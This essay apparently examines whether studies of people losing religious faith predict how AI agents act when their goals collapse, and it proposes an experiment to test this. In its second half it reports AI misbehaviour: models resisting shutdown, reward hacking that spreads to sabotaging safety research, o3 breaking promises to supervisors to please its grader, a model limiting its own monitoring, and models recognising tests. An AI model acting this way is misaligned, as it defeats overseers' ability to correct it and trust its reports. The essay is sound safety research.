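Christopher Scheitle and Amy Adamczyk (2010) used American surveys to compare people who had left strict groups, such as Jehovah's Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints, with people who had stayed and people who had left less demanding churches. Those who had left the strict groups reported worse health. Both groups of leavers had changed their religion, so the extra harm seems to come from how much else the people leaving strict groups lost. But people who were already ill may also have found a strict group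 harder to live in.

Andrew Fenelon and Sabrina Danielsen (2016) studied why people who leave a religion have poorer health and well-being. The gap disappeared once they adjusted for how often people attended services. We would expect this if belonging to a congregation protected health and well-being. But people mostly stop attending because they have stopped believing, so adjusting for attendance also removes part of the effect of losing belief.

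Rosie Luther (2023) interviewed ten former Jehovah's Witnesses, who blamed being shunned for their loneliness, feelings of worthlessness and trouble finding work. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, and people with the worst experiences may have been more likely to take part. Still, a person whose mother has stopped answering the phone has a reason for despair apart from any loss of belief.

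### The comparison that is missing

A clean test would need four groups of people.

| | Keeps their companions | Loses their companions |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps their belief** | The ordinary churchgoer | The expelled member who still believes |
| **Loses their belief** | The doubter who stays in the pews | The person who leaves a closed group |

If losing a worldview causes despair, people who stop believing but stay in their church should struggle, while believers who are expelled should cope. If losing a community causes it, the reverse should happen. If each loss makes the other worse, serious problems such as heavy drinking may appear only in people who have lost both. Studies of people who leave closed groups compare those who have kept both their belief and their community with those who have lost both, so they can't separate the effects of the two losses.

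The Sunday-law study comes closest to the top row, since most people who went shopping presumably still believed in God. But they chose to attend church less often, and nobody expelled them. Two other studies compare people who have similar company but different beliefs. Jeremy Kark and colleagues (1996) compared 11 religious kibbutzim in Israel, collective settlements whose members share work and property, with 11 similar secular ones over 16 years. Members of both had companions, work and a role, but the death rate in the secular settlements was nearly twice as high. This is the strongest evidence that religion itself matters, though religious members also pray together several times a day, and most secular members had never had a faith or had replaced it with socialism rather than simply losing it.

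Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan (2021) came closest to testing this with an experiment. They randomly assigned thousands of very poor Filipino households to receive or not receive lessons in evangelical Christianity. Some households took the lessons along with health and business classes, and others took only those classes. Six months later, the households given religious lessons were more religious and earned more, but were no more satisfied with their lives. Gaining a belief may not have the opposite effects of losing one, and a few months of lessons is a modest intervention.

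Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann (2018) tried to separate the effects of belief and community. Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia had more suicides than Catholic ones. Protestants had looser congregations, and their doctrine taught that salvation depended on God's grace rather than on a person's actions, so they may have been less sure that suicide would keep them out of heaven. Using records of church attendance and modern suicide figures, Becker and Woessmann concluded that the looser congregations mattered more. But both doctrines were Christian, and a Protestant who expected to meet God had not lost an organising value.

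Almost no one has measured what happens to people who lose their faith but stay in their community. *Hidden Heretics* (2020), by the anthropologist Ayala Fader, draws on years spent with ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York who had stopped believing but kept up appearances for the sake of their marriages and children. Some broke the rules in secret and met other doubters online. They kept their community only by deceiving the people around them, so their unhappiness could come from the lost belief or from the deception. A better test would follow members of many congregations, strict and relaxed, and ask them every few months about belief, friends, income, drinking and what they would still make an effort for. In the relaxed congregations, some people would stop believing, say so openly, and stay. If losing the belief were enough to cause despair, these people should despair even though they kept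 their community.

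## Does the human evidence apply to artificial agents? The arguments

Programmers can copy an artificial agent and remove something like its faith from one copy. Comparing the two copies would be a cleaner test than any psychologists have managed with believers, who cannot be copied. Studies of people could still help predict the results if people and programs are enough alike. De Blanc saw a use for these studies even if they are not, because engineers who want a machine to serve human values need to know how people carry those values into a new worldview.

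### People as agents trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a score, called reward, and training strengthens the computations that led to a high score. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, wrote that humans were the only existing generally intelligent agents that learn this way. That claim is now dated, because developers train the leading language models partly by reinforcement learning. But people are still the only such agents with a long record of changing their worldview and then keeping or losing what they cared about.

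Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory is an account of how reward produces values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this builds a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active around friends.

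Udell adds that the inborn circuitry is crude. When a baby gets a lollipop onto his tongue, the circuitry strengthens more or less everything the brain had just started doing, so many things that merely tended to accompany reward come to influence behaviour. Some of these grow into values that the person defends. Udell's example is a student who turns down her best law school offer because she fears the school would make her more selfish.

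If this is right, training by reward should give a program several values, as it does a person. Case (a) in the opening example, where the believer still loves their family, is possible only if the believer has several values.

Turner gives a different reason for optimism in *General alignment properties*. Physicists go on caring about their friends after they learn quantum mechanics, and children go on caring about animals after they learn about cells. He contrasts them with an imagined agent that wants diamonds. The agent takes its fifty best theories of the world, searches each for diamonds made of atoms, and adds up what it finds. If it comes to favour a physics without atoms, the search finds nothing and every course of action may score zero.

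People may manage this by keeping their everyday concepts, as Dai argued, whereas the diamond agent's goal was stated in the terms of one theory. Neural networks learn their own concepts from examples, so they are closer to people in this respect. But Turner's examples are all discoveries about what things are made of. The studies of deconversion are better evidence about people who conclude that God does not exist.

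Shard theory also has no good account of how older people learn from mistakes long after the event, when no new reward or punishment has followed, as Udell admits. Someone who reads and thinks her way out of a religion seems to be doing much the same thing. Udell expected that the theory would probably not succeed, and offered it as a research programme.

### What a language model gets from reading

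A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing, which very probably includes Mill's *Autobiography*, Tolstoy's *Confession* and many online accounts of lost faith. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of AI that works like a brain, explains why reading changes a model more than it changes a person. People imitate others because they want to, so they are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. A model doesn't need to want to imitate, because once it has learned that a certain word comes next, it outputs that word. Byrnes thinks that human-like desires, habits and beliefs come along with this imitation.

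A model in the role of someone who has lost their purpose may therefore produce despair and then recovery, because many such stories go that way. This is a real reason to expect models to resemble people, but they would resemble people as written accounts portray them. People who publish accounts of losing their faith are probably those who found it dramatic. Few write a memoir about leaving church and still caring about much the same things, although that was the usual result in Hui's surveys. Byrnes also points out that a lot of the training text is fiction. So a model might reproduce a crisis like Mill's more readily than the usual outcome, in which people's values change little.

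Text is only part of a model's training. To show how large a part, Byrnes made up figures for a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network has a 1 in 10^50 chance. Learning from text raises it to 0.1 per cent, training on ratings from people or another AI raises it to 1 per cent, and reinforcement on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 per cent. In this illustration, text multiplies the chance by 10^47 and the later training multiplies it by 300.

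Byrnes warns that reinforcement may come to matter more. If it does, reward will shape models more and human stories will shape them less, which will weaken the argument from reading and strengthen the argument from shard theory. No one can rely heavily on both arguments for the same model. Models and children also get different rewards, since a model is rewarded for things like a correct proof and a child is rewarded with food and company.

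### Drives that continue whatever a person believes

Byrnes gives the most developed argument against applying the human evidence to artificial agents in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* (last revised June 2026). He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part mostly fixed by genes, called the Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem.

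On his account, the learning part produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat candy right now," and other learned circuits predict what it will lead to, such as a sweet taste. The Steering Subsystem uses these predictions to grade the thought as good or bad. A good thought stays and can guide action, while a bad one is replaced by another. Often the Steering Subsystem just accepts the learned predictions, but it also has its own information about pain, hunger, taste and even the sight of a snake, and it can overrule them. If a person's beliefs collapse, the Steering Subsystem will still receive the signal that the stomach is empty.

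Byrnes thinks nobler aims work the same way. Someone on hunger strike for freedom may see their hunger as an urge and their wish for freedom as their true self. Byrnes thinks both come from innate drives, and that the wish for freedom gets its strength partly from social instincts such as pride.

Inborn social drives would explain why benevolence fell no further among Hui's leavers than among those who stayed in the church, because the leavers' kindness would have drawn on those drives all along. This is the most reassuring human finding, but it would then be a poor guide to machines, because engineers have not built such drives into them. Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes kindness seem good in itself to a brain-like AI.

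One of Byrnes's arguments starts with a hunger striker. If you ask her why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills, any answer invites another "why". Byrnes argues that the answers must end with something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling has to come from an innate drive. He also argues that if MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever, and "it won't start fighting for justice."

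Both arguments concern where values come from, but they don't show that a value still needs the reward once it exists. If MuZero learned chess in the normal way and its programmers then stopped both the training and the reward, it would still play good chess. Nietzsche's case against George Eliot had a similar weakness, since a morality that began with Christianity might not need Christianity now. Udell offers some evidence that learned values can even oppose reward. Most people avoid heroin because their other values would suffer, even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuitry. Byrnes could answer that the thought of becoming an addict already feels bad, for innate reasons.

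No one can settle this disagreement by turning off a person's innate drives and seeing whether kindness survives. Byrnes says he is presenting his own beliefs, not a consensus among neuroscientists. The disagreement matters most for agents that keep learning after their reward changes, because their values could fade, as an animal's attachment to a place fades when the food there runs out.

People and machines might still share some drives. In an earlier post of the series, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes distinguishes drives that any general intelligence may need, such as curiosity, from those that humans happen to have, such as kindness to friends, and any others a programmer might choose. If he is right about curiosity, a brain-like agent whose main goal collapsed might fall back on exploring, though this would hardly be pleasure or survival in the human sense.

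### Bodies, companions and saved copies

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen considers the differences between living things and language models decisive. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that values began with organisms that had to keep themselves going. A thirsty animal travels to find water, but if the electricity failed, a language model would stop and the data centre's staff would have to deal with the failure. He says natural selection gave animals an inner drive to maintain themselves, while models have only preferences acquired from text and feedback.

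He also points out that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. A model in use therefore usually receives no reward, and this changes what "pleasure takes over" could mean. The model might have learned in training to pursue whatever would score well, and might keep doing so when nothing is scored. But pleasure would not sustain the habit, nor would disappointment weaken it. Mill kept making speeches for a winter without caring about them, and a model with fixed weights could do the equivalent indefinitely, at least until something in the conversation changed its behaviour.

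Terror management theorists think people need a worldview because they fear death. A model doesn't age, and its developer can store and restart it, so it has no obvious counterpart to that fear.

It is harder to find an equivalent of other people for an artificial agent. Losing a congregation seems to have harmed some Americans, even when they probably kept their beliefs. A model has users, and sometimes other models to work with, but nobody has shown that losing them would harm it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that AI systems remain unconstrained by social norms and institutions. *Alignment is social* describes the basic alignment problem of any society as getting self-interested individuals to act for the good of others. If neighbours and institutions kept former believers decent, an agent working alone might not stay decent after a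 similar loss of belief.

Human recovery was slow and usually involved someone else, such as a therapist who expected the patient to see a friend on a set day. By contrast, a developer who notices a problem with an agent can restore an earlier copy of the model within minutes. An agent may also do a great deal in the hours before anyone notices, whereas people typically lose their faith over years.

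These differences are not reassuring. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the less human-like an AI's motivations are, the harder it is to ensure they lead to safe behaviour in situations unlike its training. If the human evidence doesn't apply, we lose a reason to expect despair or a retreat to self-preservation, but also the reason to expect most values to persist.

### If every goal vanished

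The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would share some aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help with almost any goal. Theorists call these instrumentally convergent drives. For example, an agent that wants to make diamonds has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't make any while it is off. If all its goals vanished, that reason should vanish too, so survival could not replace them as a motive.

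The reasoning is valid, but it requires the loss to be almost total. Suppose an agent gives its goal a weight of 5, and would achieve 10 units of it if it stayed on and none if it were switched off. Resisting shutdown raises its chance of staying on from 20 to 90 per cent and takes 1 point of effort. Resisting is then worth 5×10×0.7 − 1 = 34.

| What the agent cares about after the collapse | Value of resisting | Does it resist? |
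|---|---|---|
| The old goal, at its full weight of 5 | 34 | Yes |
| Nothing | −1 | No |
| The old goal, at a weight of 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The old goal, if it still makes sense (a 10 per cent chance) | 2.5 | Yes |
| Staying on for its own sake, at a value of 2 | 0.4 | Yes |

The agent stops resisting shutdown only when the weight falls below one seventh, after losing about 97 per cent of its original value. Any other goal that staying on would serve also gives the agent a reason to resist. The people in the deconversion studies kept nearly all their other values, so an agent that resembled them would keep its reasons to stay on.

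The fourth row may be the most worrying. An agent whose goal has stopped making sense might suspect that it will work out later what the goal meant. Until then it can't pursue the goal directly, but it can keep itself running and gather resources, so it may put more effort into these than before. Tolstoy said that a vague doubt about his own reasoning had kept him alive. This could happen without any fear of death, but only if the agent already cares about whatever the goal turns out to mean.

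The last row describes a means that has become an end. Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* was money, which people first want for what it buys and then for itself. Udell's account of the lollipop suggests how this could happen in a machine. If staying switched on or collecting resources often led to reward in training, training would strengthen those habits directly, and they would no longer depend on the goal they had served. How likely this is depends on how often the training tasks gave the agent a chance to do these things.

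Heylighen rejects the idea of convergent drives. He argues that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, because there are too many possible outcomes, and that nothing in how developers select models would make the models want power. His objection applies to an agent that calculates the best possible use of the universe, but not to one that merely notices it can't finish a job after being switched off. People recognize that they can't finish their work if they die without having a utility function to tell them so.

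If Turner's diamond agent had nothing left to care about, it might choose its actions at random instead of stopping. Turner gave it no penalty for acting, so all its options would have a value of zero. A powerful system that acts at random could still do damage.

### The opening example in a machine

Case (a), in which the believer loses only their faith, would occur in an agent whose goals were strengthened separately in training and don't refer to one another. Case (b), in which the believer also stops valuing family, would occur in an agent that valued some things only as means to its main goal. Researchers could tell which case applies before any collapse by telling the agent that an activity no longer serves the main goal and seeing whether it continues. To test whether reward-seeking takes over, they could offer both an intact copy and one whose main goal has been damaged a way to raise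 their scores that achieves nothing else. Because the copies start out identical, selection couldn't explain a difference between them, whereas it could with people who leave a church.

Case (c) would require a mechanism that scales all the agent's values at once, as mood may do in people. But the believer in the example stopped acting only because effort still subtracted 1 point. Suppose instead that an agent has no penalty for effort and must always pick one of the three acts, with the chance of each proportional to e raised to the power of its value before effort. With values of 17, 12 and 2, it serves the congregation 99 per cent of the time. At a twentieth of those values, the chances are 44 per cent for the congregation, 35 for the family and 21 for drinking. Apathy in such an agent would look like erratic behaviour. Researchers could detect it by repeating the same choice many times.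 They could check for real passivity by varying the penalty for each step separately from the reward, as Valton's team did with grip strength and apples.

In case (d), the emphasis shifts from faith to service to others. This could happen in a network if later training changed what a concept covers but left the goals that use it unchanged. To test this, researchers would need situations in which the old and new meanings would lead to different choices, such as whether to spend an evening preparing worship that helps nobody.

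An agent must keep learning to find new meaning. A model with fixed weights can take up a new purpose within a conversation or write one in its notes. Researchers could therefore delete the conversation and notes and see whether any of the purpose remains.

| Human finding | Likely human cause | Counterpart in an artificial agent | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most values survive the loss of a faith | Values with their own support, perhaps inborn social drives | Goals that training strengthened separately | Moderate, but weak if inborn drives did the work |
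| Hunger and pain continue whatever people believe | Signals from the body | Reward that continues while the agent is in use | Weak for fixed models, stronger for agents that keep learning |
| People give an old value a new meaning | A concept that keeps its role while its content changes | A goal tied to a concept that training alters | Moderate |
| Depressed people make less effort | Disputed, perhaps less readiness to act | A common scaling of values, with a cost for acting | Weak |
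| Some people despair and then recover | Low mood, lost purpose, help from others | Imitation of written accounts | Strong for what a model writes, weak for why |
| Suicides rose after people went to church less | Probably lost company | None that is clear | Very weak |
| A doubter goes on living | Fear of death, or suspicion of a mistake | Staying on in case the goal still makes sense | Strong for the suspicion, weak for the fear |

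## What language models do when their trained character or goals are disturbed

No experiment found so far, including in work from 2026, breaks an artificial agent's whole model of the world and records what the agent does next. Despite its title, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) studies agents that lose track of a task's state as the task gets more complicated, and then plan badly, while their goal stays the same.

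*OPINE-World* (2026) describes a case a little closer to losing one's faith. Its agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game the agent planned to win by filling three cups. When it filled all three at once and received no reward, it recorded that filling the cups "is NOT the win condition". The agent still had the higher goal of winning to go back to, which a former believer may lack.

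Other experiments disturb a model in smaller ways, and several of them bear on the four answers.

### Another character takes over

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained a finished AI assistant to write insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since found it in several families of models.

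*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. It compared a model's internal activity before and after the bad training and found features that correspond to misaligned characters, above all a "toxic persona". Strengthening these features made the model more misaligned, and weakening them made it less so. A small amount of harmless training, even on unrelated subjects, reversed the misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites a similar result, in which training on bad advice suppressed features linked to explaining and advising, and reactivating them restored the model's good behaviour.

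The assistant's values seem to have stayed in the network while another character determined the answers. If the bad training had erased them, a little unrelated text could hardly have brought them back. None of the four human answers describes this well. This partly resembles old values surviving, but the people Hui studied who left the church did not start behaving like different people when they left.

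The change is also uneven across questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the bad training partly predicted how misaligned its answer was afterwards. So the outcome depends in part on what the model had already learned.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied which characters a model has available in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. The roles differed most along one direction, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character was near the evaluators and consultants. The researchers then added activity that pushed the models toward the other end. With a small push, a model told to act as a lawyer was more likely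 to claim to be one and stop mentioning that it was an AI. With a large push, models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style.

Models also drifted from their trained character in ordinary conversations when users asked them to reflect on their own workings or were emotionally vulnerable. In one conversation, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activity within its normal range along the same direction reduced this behaviour.

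The models had not lost a purpose, so their mystical style does not seem to be a search for new meaning. Claude, Anthropic's model, has also drifted towards spiritual themes in long conversations. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers say they cannot tell where this comes from, because successive models differ in both the text they were trained on and their later training.

### When the same act means something else

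Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack while training on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the models still hacked.

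Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. Then they scored its misbehaviour in other settings, such as one where it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system for detecting misaligned AI. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than models that had not, unless they had been told in the prompt that cheating was acceptable.

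This resembles reinterpretation, because the conduct was the same and only its meaning differed. A believer who works on the Sabbath to save a life, thinking God allows it, has no reason to start seeing himself as a sinner. But the protection may not work in every model, since another team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same interpretation in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, and continued to do so when challenged. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment scale across four training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 across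 five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability that all four runs would score higher than the other five would be 0.008, the lowest probability this comparison can give with so few runs.

In a further test, models read documents linking cheating to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. After learning to cheat, these models gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but have trouble breaking an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model learned from the far larger body of text it was first trained on. They tested one model with one set of tasks, and more documents might have broken the old link. Still, the result suggests that asking a model what it believes may not reveal what shapes its behaviour. The model's answers changed,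 but the association that shaped its later behaviour apparently did not, much as people can profess a moral theory that never guided their actions.

### Following the grader

A model that pursues its training score is roughly comparable to a person in whom pleasure takes over after a loss of meaning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking broadly, as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This includes a model that seeks a high score as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

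A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards whenever the two agree. To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how a model behaved, so any change in behavior had to come from the model's own dispositions.

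Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish its coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
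| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column, calculated here from the percentages, uses the scale on which the researchers compare coding styles:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The scale is useful because a rate already near 100 per cent has little room to rise. Going from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, as does going from 90 to about 93 per cent.

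The same pattern appeared when a model had to choose whether to falsify a report. In tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did. The model's choices in conflicts between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so it had not simply become better at absorbing documents. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and that version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

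This is good evidence that training itself can produce reward-seeking, though the o3 result comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the grader in their documents may not match whatever the model represents as its grader, a problem they call "ontology mismatches".

This experiment doesn't show that reward-seeking is a fallback drive. No other goal had collapsed, and the model's tendency to follow the grader grew stronger during ordinary training, so it looks more like an organising value than a replacement for one. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval such a model tracks is undefined. That would be a real ontological crisis, but their experiment doesn't test how the model would respond to it.

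They also collect signs of reward-seeking from system cards, the safety documents developers publish with new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions that speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training score. These reports make it less likely that the o3 result is limited to one developer, but they don't measure the same thing.

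### Giving up

Google's Gemini and Gemma models sometimes produce text that reads like despair. For *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions and rejected every answer, whatever it was, over several turns. One of Gemma's milder replies included "Why is my brain struggling?" Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70 per cent of its conversations reached 5 or above, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of conversations with models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

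The replies don't establish that the models lost motivation, though they seem to show it, and Gemini Flash once announced that it would stop responding to criticism. Many of the puzzles had no solution, so a model was right to give up on them, and the scale rates wording, not effort. To show anything like the loss of motivation in depression, the researchers would have to give the model a solvable puzzle after the rejections and see whether it tried less hard.

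To find where the distress came from, Soligo's team gave models the beginning of a calm answer and let them continue it. The Gemma model trained only to predict text produced highly distressed text in 2 per cent of continuations, and the finished assistant did so in 6 per cent. The finished versions of two rival models produced none. Before the later training, all three families were broadly similar, so that training seems to have amplified a tendency in Gemma that it reduced in the others.

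The team then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with one calm and one distressed, to prefer the calm one. Highly distressed replies fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Internal signs of distress fell too, which is evidence that the training did more than remove distress from the text. But when the researchers made the retrained model continue from the middle of a breakdown, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly distressed. Soligo and colleagues do not claim to know whether such text reflects an inner state, role-play or patterns copied from human writing.

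### Survival, shutdown and having nothing to do

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested eight models in a simulated world where moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and an agent dies at zero. Nobody told the agents to survive. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure through zones of lethal poison, many gave up the task to avoid dying, and compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Those agents put survival ahead of an instruction, but they had not lost any goal that survival could replace. The simulated world also resembles many games, in which players normally try to stay alive.

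Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to shutdown more directly. They gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems, warned them of a shutdown partway through, and counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance can arise in some leading systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that, apart from those for the most resistant model, most of the results could count as evidence against a general tendency to resist. When models do resist, the cause may be the unfinished task, in which case the resistance depends on a goal that is still intact.

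*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 continuous runs of agents that had a memory but no task. It reports that each model had its own recognisable habits, and that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. These results go against the ideas that agents without a goal will try to preserve themselves or stop acting. They also differ from the random behaviour one might expect if every option were equally valuable to an agent. But these agents had never had a task to lose, so they are closer to Schnell's existentially indifferent people than to someone whose faith has collapsed.

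Self-preservation did appear after a change in how a model described itself. *Consciousness Cluster* trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claimed to be a conscious AI. It then expressed sadness about shutdown, a desire for more autonomy and a dislike of having its reasoning monitored, although none of this was in the examples. Two open models shifted the same way, but less. When users invited GPT-4.1 to edit a proposal on monitoring, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It stayed helpful and did not sabotage tasks.

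Training GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious also gave it a set of related preferences, as a religious convert might adopt more than the religion's stated beliefs. The researchers suggest that the model might have become more human-like or might be playing the role of a conscious AI. Role-play seems a strong possibility, because telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much larger effect than the training.

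### Slow drift

A goal can also weaken while an agent works. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones over more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Every agent drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure from the researchers. This seems to be partly because agents increasingly continued the patterns in their record as it grew. The behavior is closer to Merton's ritualism or Mill's speeches, where a habit continues without the aim behind it, than to a new motive. Agents can do much worse on longer tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically.

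### Copied from stories or produced by training

A model in distress may be continuing a story it has read, or its training may have rewarded something that leads to distress. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) shows how readily a model's distress can take the form of a human story. Researchers asked Gemini about its past, in the way a therapist might, without suggesting that it was traumatised. Gemini described its training as a childhood under "Strict Parents" and linked this to a present fear of making mistakes. It got the facts about its training roughly right, but told them like a human memoir.

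The best way to separate the two sources is to change one and keep the other fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the stories in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small models from scratch on text with different amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding accounts of bad behaviour made the models more misaligned, while adding accounts of good behaviour cut misaligned responses from 45 to 9 per cent. The effect shrank but persisted after later training. Højmark compared early and late versions that were trained on the same text and differed only in the amount of reinforcement.

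On this evidence, the toxic persona and the theatrical characters probably came from the pretraining text, and later training determined how easily they appeared. Gemma's distress has the same two sources. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 is the clearest effect of later training. No one has yet compared the two sources for the survival-like behaviour or for the preferences of models that claim consciousness, but I would guess that stories in the pretraining text explain much of both.

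### A model that changes its own mind

In nearly all these experiments, researchers changed the model from outside, by adding to its internal activity or training it on chosen examples. That may be more like injury or intoxication than like losing a faith. The rats without dopamine stopped eating because their brains were damaged, so they are poor evidence of what people do after reading a convincing argument.

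The objection is weaker against Højmark's experiment. The documents used in it changed what the model treated as true about the grader, and the model then acted on its existing dispositions. People also lose their faith partly through books and other people. But a doubting believer might weigh what they read or hear against other evidence before accepting it, and the model did not do this with the documents.

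It is uncertain how far current models revise their aims in response to evidence they find themselves. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the agents' working environments. In one set of tasks, agents saw a note that a certain command would return the whole solution in over 90 per cent of attempts, but ran the command in fewer than 7 per cent. An agent that ignores a complete solution could also ignore evidence that its goal makes no sense.

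Correcting an agent's belief may not change what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared what agents in a simple grid world represented about their surroundings with how they acted. Changes in the correctness of their explicit beliefs explained only a small part of the changes in their actions. Editing the text of their reasoning redirected their choices far more than editing an internal representation did.

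### An experiment that would come closer

A better experiment would give an agent an organising value and let it discover for itself that the value rests on a mistake. For example, the agent could live in a simulated town and keep an archive for the Founders, an invented people who are supposed to return and read it. Because the Founders are invented, the agent could not draw on existing stories about how their servants behave when the Founders turn out to be a myth.

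Researchers would first train the agent on documents about the Founders. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such training works best when the documents are consistent and state the claim directly, while realism matters much less. Reinforcement learning would then reward the agent for archive work, helping the townspeople and keeping its power supply running. Half the copies would learn to help people because the Founders command it, and the other half would learn to help without being given a reason. The two groups would correspond to believers who love their family out of duty to God and believers who would love them anyway.

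The rewards would then stop, but the agents would keep learning from their own notes. One group would find evidence that the Founders never existed, such as their supposed letters in a townsman's handwriting. A second would find something equally surprising but irrelevant to its goal. A third would learn the same thing about the Founders as the first, but through new training documents. Comparing the first and third groups would test the objection about outside interference. To check that the agents believed what they had learned, researchers could let them bet scarce supplies on whether a letter to the Founders would get a reply.

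| What the agent does afterwards | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Leaves the archive and helps people as before | Its other values had their own support |
| Keeps the archive, now for the townspeople | Reinterpretation |
| Keeps pressing a switch that only raises its score | Reward-seeking takes over |
| Stores far more power than any task needs | Self-preservation takes over |
| Stops acting when each step costs supplies, but not when steps are free | Motivation fails |
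| Starts a project that training never rewarded, and resumes it without its notes | New meaning |

The researchers would need to compare every row with the group that found the irrelevant surprise, since any shock might change an agent's habits. They would also need several separate training runs in each group, because copies from the same run share its chance effects. They could repeat everything with small models trained from scratch, as Tice's team did, and leave stories of lost faith and rebellious machines out of the training data for half of them. If only the models trained on such stories broke down, they probably copied the breakdown from the stories.

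The agents could later find proof that the Founders were real after all. If an agent then went straight back to the archive, it would have kept its old value all along, like the assistant character that came back after a little harmless training.

The hardest problem is that a capable model may recognise the town as a test. Some of the models in Højmark's study reasoned that a conflict between grader and user was a trap, and chose the answer they expected the evaluators to prefer. Researchers could look for such reasoning in the agents' notes and internal activity, and run the town for long enough that performing for the evaluators would use up supplies an agent needed for something else.
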